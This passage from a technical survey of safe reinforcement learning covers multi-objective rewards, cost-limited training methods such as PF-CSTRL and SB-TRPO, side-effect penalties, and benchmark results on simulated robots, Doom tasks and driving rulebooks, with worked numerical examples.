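Cost limits and strict rankings require designers to decide before training how safety relates to performance. With a vector reward, they can postpone part of that decision by training several policies, each with a different trade-off, and letting people choose among them. Hayes and Rădulescu (2022) give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, where operators want to generate power, avoid irrigation shortages and reduce the risk of flooding. Designers who want a single policy can combine the components of the vector with a nonlinear function instead of fixed weights, so that serious harm counts disproportionately.

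### Choosing after training

The simplest way to get several policies is to train repeatedly with different weights, but a weighted sum can miss policies such as B, whatever the weights. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, instead splits the search for the Pareto front into a series of problems that ordinary single-objective algorithms can solve. The method searches for one policy at a time and keeps an upper bound on the gap between the policies found so far and the true front.

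Training separately for every compromise can also mean driving again for every compromise. Li and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called PF-CSTRL, which explores once and then computes a safe policy for any preference from the stored data. Suppose a delivery trip has 100 steps, each with at most one near miss, and the cost limit is an average of 5 near misses per trip. The company already has a cautious rule-based controller that averages 1. The algorithm then works as follows:

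1. Compute a candidate policy that visits the situations about which the data reveal least. Speed and energy use play no part yet.
2. Calculate the highest average cost that the candidate could have, given the data so far. Suppose this is 9.
3. Toss a weighted coin before the trip to choose between the candidate and the cautious controller. Here each has a probability of one half, because 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.
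4. Record the states, actions, costs and separate rewards from the trip, then return to step 1.
5. When exploration ends, ask someone how much each performance objective matters and compute a policy from the stored data, with the same check on cost.

Repeating step 5 with different preferences traces out the front, with no further driving. The preference weights $\lambda_i$ apply to each objective's shortfall from $V_i^*$, the best value that any safe policy could achieve on it. The algorithm minimises

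$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_i\,(V_i^* + \iota - V_i^{\pi})}{\mu}\right)$$

over the safe policies, where $\iota$ is a small constant. When the smoothing parameter $\mu$ is small, this is close to the largest weighted shortfall. Suppose the best safe values are 10 minutes and 8 units of energy saved. Policy P saves 9 minutes and 3 units, and policy Q saves 7 minutes and 6 units. With weights of 0.5 each, P's largest weighted shortfall is 2.5 and Q's is 1.5, so Q wins. With weights of 0.9 on time and 0.1 on energy, P wins by 0.9 to 2.7.

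Li and colleagues prove that exact solutions for all positive weights cover the whole safe Pareto front. The proof relies on policies that can choose actions at random. A weighted sum would not single out every policy on the front, because all the policies along a straight stretch of it tie.

Before choosing, the company can test the candidates and compare their records, which might look like this:

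| Weights (time, energy) | Minutes saved | Energy saved | Near misses per trip | Trips with more than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 9 | 3 | 4.9 | 41% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 4 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 3% |

All three policies meet the limit on average, but the last column shows why the company might give up two minutes to use the second. Röpke also develops methods that compare policies by their full distributions of outcomes, since averages would hide this difference.

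### What zero violation guarantees

Li and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, no policy exceeds the cost limit. This guarantee also covers the policies that PF-CSTRL computes after exploring. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a safe policy whose costs are known and strictly below every limit.

"Zero violation" here refers to expected cost, averaged over the coin toss in step 3. On the first trip, the alternative to the cautious controller is a policy that acts at random. Random driving could cause up to 100 near misses, so in the example the algorithm would choose it with a probability of about 4 per cent, since 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 1 is roughly 5. The resulting policy counts as safe even though the vehicle has a 1 in 25 chance of steering at random. Li and colleagues also cover limits on individual steps, which prevent a policy from offsetting a dangerous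 step with a safe one later in the trip, but these are still limits on averages.

Learning is slower when the cautious controller's cost is close to the limit, because one term in the bound on lost performance is proportional to $1/(\text{limit} - \text{controller's cost})^2$. If the controller averaged 4 near misses instead of 1, this term would be 16 times as large. The loss from limited exploration shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, so halving it takes four times as many trips. If the company knows that a controller is safe but doesn't know its costs, the algorithm first runs that controller repeatedly to estimate them, and the guarantee still holds.

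### Could someone choose an unsafe policy?

An ordinary Pareto front makes this easy. Policy A, with 10 collisions per 1,000 trips, is on the same front as B and C, and a manager who is behind on deliveries may well pick it. Deleting the unsafe policies is not enough, because the front may be missing some of the best safe ones, as in the playground example.

In PF-CSTRL, the preference weights apply only to performance, so a manager can put all the weight on speed and still get a policy whose expected cost is within the limit. However, the manager can choose a policy whose expected cost reaches the limit, and the algorithm does not protect against harms that the cost leaves out. Whoever sets the limit can also set it too high.

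With a single reward, the designer also chooses a trade-off, but does so in advance and often without seeing the consequences. The CARLA reward that gave almost no weight to a total wreck was also an unsafe trade-off. Offering several policies makes the trade-off visible, but it may leave the decision to someone who knows less about the system or gains more from speed.

### Resolving conflicts between objectives

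Some designers want one balanced policy instead of a list of policies. In *Safe and Balanced*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) train such a policy under cost limits. Like CRPO, their method improves performance while the estimated costs are acceptable and otherwise reduces one of the costs that are too high.

The gradients of the performance objectives can also conflict with one another. Suppose the gradient for speed is (4, 0) and the gradient for comfort is (−1, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0.5). A small step in that direction improves speed at a rate of 6 but changes comfort at a rate of −1. A step in the direction (1, 2) improves speed at a rate of 4 and comfort at a rate of 1. To find directions like this, Gu and colleagues solve

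$$\max_{d}\ \Big\{\min_i\ \xi_i\, g_i \cdot d \;-\; \frac{\psi_1}{2}\, d^{\top} F d \;-\; \frac{\psi_2}{2}\,\lVert d - v_0 \rVert^2 \Big\}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for objective $i$ and $\xi_i$ its preference weight. The first term favours the direction $d$ whose smallest weighted improvement is largest. The second discourages large changes to the policy, with $F$ measuring how sensitive the policy is to its parameters, and the third keeps $d$ near the weighted average gradient $v_0$.

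Gu and colleagues select the final policy at random from those that appeared to meet the limits during training. They prove that its expected cost exceeds each limit by at most a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of updates. The theorem applies to problems with a finite table of states and actions, and assumes that the weights on the gradients stay bounded. It also requires either increasingly accurate value estimates or unbiased estimates combined with slowly changing weights. It does not cover the neural networks used in the experiments, and it allows violations during training. In most of the simulated robot tasks, Gu and colleagues did not start correcting violations until after 40 rounds of training.

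Gu and colleagues compared their method with LP3, an earlier method that adjusts constraint weights. On a walking task with a cost limit of 1.5, their policy earned more than 800 for movement and 600 for height, while LP3 earned about 250 and 800. Neither result dominates the other, although most people would probably prefer the higher movement score in a walking task. On a humanoid task, the new method earned at least 400 for moving left and about 600 for moving forward, while LP3 earned roughly 400 and 300. Gu and colleagues suggest that their policies may do better because they go right up to the limits. Both methods keep safety separate, so the comparison cannot show whether separation helped.

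### Counting losses more steeply than gains

A designer can also make serious harm hard to outweigh without setting a limit. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that systems built around several values have received too little attention. In related experiments, the three researchers combined objectives by a "soft maximin" rule. A strict maximin rule judges a policy only by its worst objective. The soft version gives bad results extra influence but still gives some credit for good ones. Their main function transforms each objective's value $x$ and adds up the results:

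$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count exponentially more. Suppose a fast policy scores 100 on time and −5 on safety, and a careful one scores 2 and 0. A plain sum prefers the fast policy by 95 to 2. After the transformation, the fast policy scores

$$\ln(101) + (1 - e^{5}) \approx 4.6 - 147.4 = -142.8$$

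and the careful one scores $\ln(3) + 0 \approx 1.1$. To make up for a safety score of −5, the fast policy would need a time score of about $10^{64}$.

Much smaller gains can offset smaller losses. A gain of about 4.6 offsets a loss of 1, and a gain of about 594 offsets a loss of 2. Another function the researchers tested uses $1 - e^{-x}$ for gains as well, so no gain counts for more than 1, and no single gain can offset a loss greater than about 0.69. But this function barely increases once gains are large, and during training it did well in only one of four test worlds.

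Using the curve still requires choosing weights, because its effect depends on the units. If the company recorded each near miss as 0.1 instead of 1, the fast policy's safety score would be −0.5. Its total would then be about 4.0, higher than the careful policy's.

The result also depends on whether the function is applied to averages or to single trips. If a trip has a 1 per cent chance of a safety score of −5 and otherwise scores 0, the average score is −0.05, which the function turns into about −0.05. Applying the function to each trip before averaging gives 0.01 × −147.4, or about −1.5. The researchers applied it to expected values, which can hide rare disasters, much as an average cost limit can.

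### Rewards after deployment

Applying a curved function to each trip's total captures rare harm better, but the vehicle then needs a record of the trip so far. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step task in which the score is the smaller of the two objectives' totals. The first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between the same two rewards. If it remembers what it received, it can always finish with (4, 4), for a score of 4. Without that memory, it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

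This policy needs its reward signal on every trip, whereas an ordinary policy needs it only during training. That may be impractical if, for example, the company counted near misses with roadside cameras at a test site. *Saute RL* has the same difficulty, since the vehicle must track how much of its safety budget it has used.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but adding it only at deployment can fail. In the two-step task, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), which doesn't show which reward the agent received, so the agent would still average 2. If a different first step guaranteed a total of (3, 3), an agent trained with the predicted rewards from the start would learn to take it and score 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the model during training if the real rewards will be unavailable at deployment.

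### Penalising side effects

The methods so far assume that designers can list the harms they want to avoid. Low-impact agents have a more general safety objective, which is to change as little as possible about the world beyond what the task requires. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, derive the safety signal directly from changes in the observed state of the environment, so nobody has to write a penalty for each kind of damage. In simplified form, if $\Phi(s)$ is minus the amount of change in state $s$, the signal at each step is

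$$r^{A}_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r^{A}_t = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so only the lasting change counts. For example, an agent loses a point when it opens a door and gets the point back when it closes the door.

The designer still has to define "change". *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) divides this into two choices, the baseline state and the measure of deviation from it. If the baseline is how the street looked when the vehicle set off, the vehicle may lose points because a resident has moved a bin. The paper proposes measuring deviation by which states the agent can still reach. Breaking a bottle then counts for more than moving one, because no later action can undo the break.

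Vamplew, Foale and colleagues compared low-impact agents with a single-objective agent that learned only from the task reward. They judged the agents by a score that included side effects, but did not give the agents this score. The soft maximin researchers later reran four of the test worlds with 100 repetitions per method. Their weighted-sum agent received the safety signal as well as the task reward, so the rerun compares agents that combine the two with agents that keep them separate.

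In two of the worlds, the agent carries bottles along a corridor. Taking two at a time is faster but risks dropping one. Dropped bottles break in one world and can be picked up again in the other. In the doors world, the shortest path leads through doors that the agent should close behind it. In the box world, the quickest way past a box is to push it into a corner, where the agent cannot retrieve it. The table gives the average final score on the hidden measure.

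| World | Weighted sum | Thresholded ranking | Soft maximin | Weighted sum, safety × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Box | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

The scoring rules show roughly how often side effects occurred. In the doors world, a score of 25 matches a six-move trip with both doors left open, and 43 matches an eight-move trip with both closed. The weighted-sum agent therefore left the doors open almost every time, and the two agents that treated safety separately never did. In the box world, the weighted-sum agent put the box in the corner every time, and the thresholded-ranking agent never did. The soft maximin agent's average score is consistent with 81 bad runs out of 100. In the breakable bottles world, an agent that carries two bottles past three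 risky squares, with a 10 per cent chance of a drop on each square, breaks a bottle on about 27 per cent of trips. The weighted-sum agent's score is close to what this breakage rate would produce.

When the researchers multiplied the safety signal by 100, the weighted sum matched the thresholded ranking in all four worlds, so its earlier failures came from too small a weight on safety. The thresholded ranking also depended on tuning, because its threshold suited the original scale. When the researchers divided the safety signal by 10, the thresholded ranking left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner, as the weighted sum had done earlier.

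A suitable weight may be harder to find in more complicated worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested fixed penalties for disrupting patterns of cells unrelated to the task. The penalties almost always reduced performance, and no single penalty was clearly best. In one task, even fairly mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit and did not make it safer.

A separate safety objective can rank below performance. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) considers harms that designers failed to foresee, which the agent learns about after deployment from human feedback or its own exploration. The agent puts its main task first but may give up a set amount of performance, called slack, to reduce these side effects. With a slack of 5 per cent, a vehicle that could deliver 40 parcels a day may deliver as few as 38 to avoid splashing pedestrians.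 If avoiding all splashes meant delivering only 35, the vehicle would still splash some pedestrians.

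## Tests on simulated robots

Most comparisons of safe training methods use physics simulators, where a robot can hit an obstacle thousands of times without hurting anyone. Researchers can train the same robot on reward alone, on reward minus a fixed penalty for safety violations, and on reward with a separate limit on violations, then compare the results. Many studies leave out the fixed-penalty version, which makes it hard to judge how much separating safety from reward helps.

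### The earlier benchmarks

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, with three simulated robots and three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box, all among hazards). *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced Safety Gym's outdated physics software and added more robots and tasks. OmniSafe, a library of training algorithms, and GUARD, another benchmark, also appeared in 2023.

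Ji and colleagues compared constrained methods with PPO, a widely used training algorithm that normally optimises only for reward. When a four-legged robot had to run under a speed limit, PPO's cost was 38 times the cost limit. Adding a multiplier reduced the cost to 0.22 times the limit and the reward to 54 per cent of ordinary PPO's. Over six such tasks, the multiplier cut cost by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent.

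Navigation was harder. The multiplier method exceeded the limit on 6 of 20 navigation tasks, and on the five that involved buttons it earned at most 22 per cent of PPO's reward.

These experiments had no fixed-penalty group, which matters most for the speed tasks. In CRAX's humanoid speed task, a plain penalty removed almost all the cost, so a penalty might have done much the same here.

### Twenty-four tests with one cost limit

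CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A ball-shaped robot reaches goals, circles a point or pushes a block. A humanoid runs under a speed limit or a low ceiling. A six-legged spider walks while keeping certain feet off the ground, a two-legged walker steps around hazard zones, and a robot arm reaches for a target. Higher levels mostly add hazards or tighten the rules.

Tomilin and colleagues trained ordinary PPO, PPO with a fixed penalty of 1.0 per unit of cost, and six constrained methods on all 24 combinations, with ten seeds each and a cost limit of 25. The table shows the number of tests on which each method's average cost stayed below the limit. The last two columns, calculated from the published averages, give each method's highest cost on any test and its median reward as a share of ordinary PPO's reward on the same test.

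| Method | Level 1 (of 8) | Level 2 (of 8) | Level 3 (of 8) | All (of 24) | Highest cost | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1,244.7 | 100% |
| Fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 418.0 | 68% |
| Ordinary multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 25.3 | 44% |
| Three-term multiplier | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 26.5 | 42% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 | 32.5 | 47% |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 29.0 | 57% |
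| CRPO | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 36.3 | 51% |
| Saute RL | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 480.5 | 85% |

The ordinary multiplier method, usually called the Lagrangian version, was the only one to meet every limit on levels 2 and 3. It missed only one limit, on level 1, where its cost was 25.3.

The number of tests passed can be misleading because it doesn't show how badly a method failed the others. CRPO passed only two more tests than the fixed penalty, but its cost never exceeded 36.3, while the fixed penalty's reached 418. The three-term multiplier failed five tests, each by 1.5 or less. Margins that small are weak evidence of failure, because results vary between seeds. Even with ten seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 5 per cent either side of the average on the easiest tasks and about 30 per cent on the hardest.

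Saute RL keeps safety cost separate from reward but can still fail. On most tasks it behaved much like ordinary PPO. Its results depended heavily on the discount applied to the remaining safety budget. In the goal-reaching task, a discount of 0.95 led to a cost of about 100. A discount of 0.999 reduced the cost to 0.2, but the robot's reward was then negative.

The fixed penalty, which had a weight of 1.0 on every level, worked well on level 1 but badly on the harder levels. On level 1, the spider must keep two feet off the ground, and the penalized version had a cost of 23. On level 3, it must keep four feet off the ground, and the cost was 116, not far below the 136 of ordinary PPO. A multiplier adjusts its weight on each level, but Tomilin and colleagues did not test heavier fixed penalties.

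A robot can meet the limit without doing its job. On the spider's third level, five of the six constrained methods met the limit with rewards between 0.0 and 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO. P3O counts as the best safe method on that test with a reward of 0.1. On the walker's third level, the fixed penalty did best. With a cost of 8.9, it earned a reward of 4,303, about twice that of any constrained method that met the limit.

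### Does tuning the penalty close the gap?

A fairer test of the fixed penalty would try several weights. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) did this in six tasks built on the video game Doom. The agents are game characters with only a first-person view, but the study includes all three groups: reward only, fixed penalty and constrained methods. A separate experiment on the easiest level trained agents with four penalty weights. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

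| Task | Approximate limit | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1.0 | Weight 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons without overloading | 50 | 16.4, 9.1 | 3.9, 1.6 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Collect items around lava | 50 | 128.6, 92.2 | 42.3, 19.1 | 25.9, 6.0 | 17.6, 2.1 |
| Descend a cave without falling | 50 | 609.7, 408.4 | 441.6, 399.1 | 196.9, 2.3 | 203.5, 1.2 |
| Collect medicine but not poison | 5 | 94.9, 50.5 | 57.0, 23.1 | 18.3, 6.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
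| Shoot targets near bystanders | 5 | 109.6, 41.3 | 86.7, 33.2 | 64.8, 24.6 | 30.4, 8.6 |
| Detonate barrels near bystanders | 5 | 35.3, 13.3 | 27.9, 10.3 | 18.4, 6.4 | 0.6, 0.2 |

In each of the three tasks with a limit of about 50, at least one weight let the agent meet the limit and still earn a useful reward. But the right weight differed between tasks. In the weapon-delivery task, 0.1 was enough to meet the limit, and 1.0 almost stopped the agent from delivering any weapons. The cave task required a weight above 0.5.

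None of the four weights worked well on the tasks with a limit of about 5. In the medicine and barrel tasks, a weight of 2.0 met the limit but left almost no reward. A weight slightly above 1.0 would probably have come close to the limit, since the costs at 1.0 were 6.0 and 6.4. In the shooting task, even a weight of 2.0 was too small to meet the limit.

In the cave, an agent can leap to the bottom and take heavy damage, or follow the winding path down. Doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the cost from 399 to 2, and none of the tested weights produced a cost near 50. The delivery vehicle behaved similarly, switching from driving dangerously to staying parked when the weight passed 1.

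HASARD concludes that a tuned penalty can find many trade-offs but "cannot satisfy a given safety budget". This claim is too strong, because several of the paper's penalties met the limits.

The main HASARD results come from a separate set of runs and compare a penalty weight of 1.0 with the three-term multiplier. Results differ between the two sets even at the same weight, so comparisons should stay within one set. In the medicine task, the multiplier had a higher reward than the penalty (38.2 against 28.2) and a lower cost (4.9 against 6.8). In the cave, both met the limit, but the penalty had a slightly higher reward (237.7 against 231.5) and a much lower cost (0.7 against 43.9).

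Multiplier methods also have settings to tune, but these have less effect on the final cost. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues raised the multiplier's update speed from 3 to 30. The final cost stayed between 24.9 and 25.2 in the block-pushing task and varied more, from 22.3 to 28.3, in the robot-arm task. When they changed the cost limit to 15 or 35, the final cost rose and fell with it on every task.

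Tuning therefore narrows the gap, and on some tasks closes it. But with the multiplier, the designer doesn't have to search for a new weight for each task.

### How much reward the robots lost

Constrained methods usually earned much less reward than ordinary PPO. On levels 1, 2 and 3 of CRAX, the ordinary multiplier method earned a median of 62, 40 and 23 per cent of PPO's reward. On HASARD's easiest level, it earned between 37 and 82 per cent of PPO's reward, and the three-term version earned between 55 and 95 per cent.

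The loss of reward depends on the method as well as the task. In the first level of block pushing, FOCOPS earned almost the same reward as PPO (64.3 against 64.5) at about a ninth of the cost (24.4 against 227.7). But in the first humanoid speed task, it earned only 4 per cent of PPO's reward. P3O had the highest reward within the limit on 8 of the 24 tests, more than any other method. But among P3O, FOCOPS and the two multiplier methods, P3O violated the limit most during training on level 1 in all but one of the tasks where any of the four exceeded it.

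Avoiding hazards can also increase the reward. On the second level of the goal-reaching task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 73.3, compared with 30.0 for PPO. That level adds solid obstacles, so a robot that steers around them probably also reaches its goals faster.

General training settings account for some of the apparent loss of reward from adding a safety constraint. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy. In a smaller experiment with three seeds, tightening this limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the multiplier method's reward for block pushing from 25.3 to 81.2, while the cost stayed just under 25. The new reward is higher than ordinary PPO's with the original setting. Ordinary PPO might also improve with the new setting, so the comparison does not show that the cost limit has no effect on reward, but the original results clearly overstated how much reward is lost to it.

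A robot can also lose reward because it never learns the harder task. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues used the three-term method to train agents for level 3 of the medicine task. An agent trained only on that level earned a reward of 6.7, while one that spent the same total time on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn earned 18.8. TheSecond agent's cost was higher, at 4.9 compared with 3.9, but still within the limit of about 5. Starting with easier levels also helped with some CRAX tasks, but not with goal reaching.

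In CRAX, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the multiplier method's reward by much more than raising the limit to 35 increased it. A designer who tightens a limit slightly may therefore lose more reward than they would expect from the effect of loosening it earlier.

### Learning from images

The robots in the main CRAX experiments receive positions, speeds and distances to nearby objects as numbers. Real robots often have to work these out from camera images. Tomilin and colleagues repeated the level 1 tests with small colour images from a camera mounted on the robot or placed outside it. They trained PPO, the ordinary multiplier method, P3O and FOCOPS.

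No method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks. Ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost limit, also failed, so the limit was not the main obstacle. On the other three tasks (goal reaching, circling and block pushing), every method earned less reward from camera images than from numerical observations, and results were worse with the outside camera than with the one on the robot. No method learned to push the block using the outside camera. The constrained methods sacrificed reward and still did not reliably stay within the cost limit.

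HASARD shows that, in some settings, agents can learn from images while staying within a cost limit. The agents use a network with memory and choose from a short list of actions suited to each task. When Tomilin and colleagues gave them the full set of game controls, the ordinary multiplier method still met the limits, but its reward in the cave fell from 147 to 41.

Making objects easier to recognise also helps. In the second level of the weapons task, the researchers gave each type of object its own colour, so the agent no longer had to identify it by texture. Reward rose by 21 per cent at a similar safety cost. Some of the reward lost in these tests was therefore due to the agent's difficulty in seeing hazards rather than in balancing them against the task.

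### A cost limit of zero

A limit of 25 makes little sense if each unit of cost is a collision with a person. But if the limit is zero, the cost can never be below it, so the multiplier can never decrease. If the multiplier starts too low, the robot remains unsafe for a long time, and once it is too high, the robot stays too cautious.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compares a new method with ten existing constrained methods, each given a cost limit of zero, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. Each update in the new method must achieve a set share of the largest cost reduction available, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. The paper measures the share of episodes without a violation, and the average reward when episodes with a violation count as zero. The table shows selected results for a robot that must reach goals among hazards and fragile vases. A negative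 reward means that the robot tended to move away from its goal.

| Method | Episodes without violation | Reward, violations counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 79% | 0.09 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO with multiplier | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 |
| CUP | 15% | 0.95 |

Setting the limit to zero did not eliminate violations. Even the safest method broke the rule in about one episode in eight, and it failed at the task. SB-TRPO offers a better compromise between safety and performance, but nearly a third of its episodes contained a violation. On three easier tasks, at least 98 per cent of its episodes were free of violations.

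Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method reaches zero cost in problems with finitely many states and actions, if a zero-cost policy exists. They attribute the remaining violations partly to noisy estimates and partly to costs that appear only when the robot touches a hazard, so it gets little warning of near misses. They recommend adding other safeguards when the robot is in use. The study compares ways of enforcing a limit, but it doesn't measure the value of having one because it has no reward-only or fixed-penalty group.

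The effect of relaxing the limit to 15 varied widely between tasks. For a swimming robot with a speed limit, CPO's share of episodes without violations fell from 99 per cent to 0.1 per cent. An average limit of 15 permits a few violations in every episode. Wagner and colleagues say that the relaxed limit brought no substantial gain in reward on the easier tasks, but this is not true of every method. For a car driving in circles, CPO's reward rose from about 1 to 8.3, even with violating episodes counted as zero, while its share of episodes without violations fell from 99 to 54 per cent.

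HASARD also has a version with a limit of zero, in which a violation ends the episode or erases most of the agent's progress. The ordinary multiplier method earned almost nothing on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, set in a cave, it learned to climb down with few falls and earned 194, while the reward-only and fixed-penalty agents jumped, which ended the episode, and earned less than 40. The fixed penalty earned almost nothing on four tasks, so excessive caution is not limited to constrained methods.

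### A single reward that did better than cost limits

Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report results that count against keeping safety separate. Their method, SORL, trains two networks to estimate the risk that the robot will fail later, with distant failures counting for less. It then uses the higher of the two estimates, $q$, to change the ordinary reward $r$:

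$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} (1 - wq)\,r & \text{if the robot is still safe and } r \ge 0 \\ wq\,r & \text{if the robot is still safe and } r < 0 \\ -C & \text{if the robot fails} \end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is a weight and $C$ is a large penalty. With $w = 1$ and an estimated risk of 0.3, a reward of 10 becomes 7 and a reward of −10 becomes −3. If the risk is zero, the reward of 10 is unchanged and the reward of −10 becomes 0. Risky actions therefore become less attractive before any failure occurs, and the robot still maximises a single number.

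Honari and colleagues compared SORL with six other methods on seven simulated tasks. In four, robots had to run without falling or exceeding a speed limit. In two, a robot had to circle without leaving a safe region, and in the last, a robotic hand had to turn an egg without crushing it. SORL had the highest reward and the fewest failures on two tasks. On three others, it had clearly fewer failures and a comparable reward. On the remaining two, it had a higher reward and a failure rate close to the lowest.

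One of the six methods used a fixed penalty for failure, without the learned estimate of risk. SORL outperformed it, which suggests that early warnings of danger helped. An ordinary penalty for crushing the egg applies only once the egg breaks, although the robot can learn from repeated failures which grips are dangerous. SORL includes an estimate of that danger in the reward for each action.

These results are hard to compare with those from CRAX. Honari and colleagues counted failures during training, and each failure ended the episode. CRAX measures the finished policy, and a robot can incur many costs in one episode. A method that quickly learns to avoid failure has an advantage when failures are counted during training, even if another method would be equally safe by the end.

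SORL also keeps safety separate for part of the process, because it learns the risk estimate from a separate signal before combining that estimate with the reward. Its success is evidence that the final objective does not need a separate cost, but not that a designer can do without measuring safety separately.

SORL still needs tuning. Honari and colleagues prove that a large enough weight makes every safe action more valuable than every unsafe one, assuming, among other things, that failure follows an irreversible mistake within a fixed maximum delay and that a given state either always or never counts as a failure. They then set the weight relative to this threshold, choosing a different setting for each task. For a two-legged walker, more aggressive settings, including some outside the guarantee, gave higher rewards with fewer violations. A four-legged robot needed a more cautious setting.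 None of these settings corresponds to a stated number of failures, so a company that accepts at most 5 collisions per 1,000 trips would still have to find the right setting by trial and error.

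## Driving

In driving research, the idea of ranking safety above other objectives comes largely from motion planning, where software compares possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one. For years, this software did not use reinforcement learning.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company. Each rule gives a possible path a score of zero if the path respects the rule, and a higher score for a worse violation. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Path $x$ is at least as good as path $y$ if, for every rule $r$ that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule $r'$ that $x$ violates less:

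$$r(x) > r(y) \implies r'(x) < r'(y) \ \text{ for some } r' \text{ ranked above } r$$

If a rulebook ranks all its rules from most to least important, the ordering is lexicographic. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, and some paths then cannot be compared until the developers add another priority.

The scores measure how bad a violation is. For a speed limit, the score can be the time spent above it. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes.

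In one experiment on a Renault Zoe research car, the planner received data showing two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. At 9.5 m/s, with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed about 13 m to stop. With a single rule for all collisions, the planner steered into the oncoming lane because the longer path left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against traffic. The second ranking avoided blame but led to a faster impact, so the safety of a strict ranking depends on the order chosen for its rules.

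Censi and colleagues want regulators to set the safety and liability priorities. They report about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production code and estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. The ranking guided the planner while the car drove and played no part in training. Later planning research has kept this approach. For example, *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) tests ranked rules in simulation on 150 scenarios from Waymo's recorded traffic data.

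### A ranking inside the learning algorithm

Some researchers turned rulebooks into rewards for reinforcement learning, but they gave higher-ranked objectives larger weights and added everything up. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm and colleagues kept the objectives apart during training as well. (The paper that proposes the Safety First axiom has the same main title but is a separate work.)

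The ranking has five levels. Safety comes first and covers collisions and leaving the road. Risk comes second and rewards the car for keeping its distance from others, so avoiding near misses takes priority over making progress. Lane keeping, progress and comfort follow in that order. A neural network receives camera images and laser measurements and chooses a target speed and a position within the lane. A conventional planner then turns these into a path.

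For each action and each objective, the network estimates a range of outcomes from worst to best. The method rescales these estimates, then constructs an ideal action by taking the best value that any action offers at each point in the range. An action's shortfall is its average distance from this ideal:

$$D(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\,Z_k(a) - \max_{b} Z_k(b)\,\Big|$$

Here $Z_k(a)$ is the rescaled outcome of action $a$ at point $k$ of $K$. One action beats another on an objective if its shortfall is smaller by more than the tolerance. Suppose the network has these safety estimates for two actions:

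| Action | Bad case | Middle case | Good case | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Swerve | −2.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ideal | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

The safety shortfalls of braking and swerving differ by 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.2, the agent rules out swerving and brakes. With a tolerance of 0.4, it treats the two actions as equally safe and uses the risk objective to choose between them.

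As printed, the formula gives a rare disaster no more weight than an ordinary average would, although Abouelazm and colleagues present it as a comparison of whole distributions. No action can exceed the ideal at any point, so an action's shortfall always equals the ideal's average minus the action's average. The difference between two actions' shortfalls is therefore the difference between their averages. In the table, braking averages 0.07 and swerving −0.23, a difference of 0.3, which is also the difference between their shortfalls.

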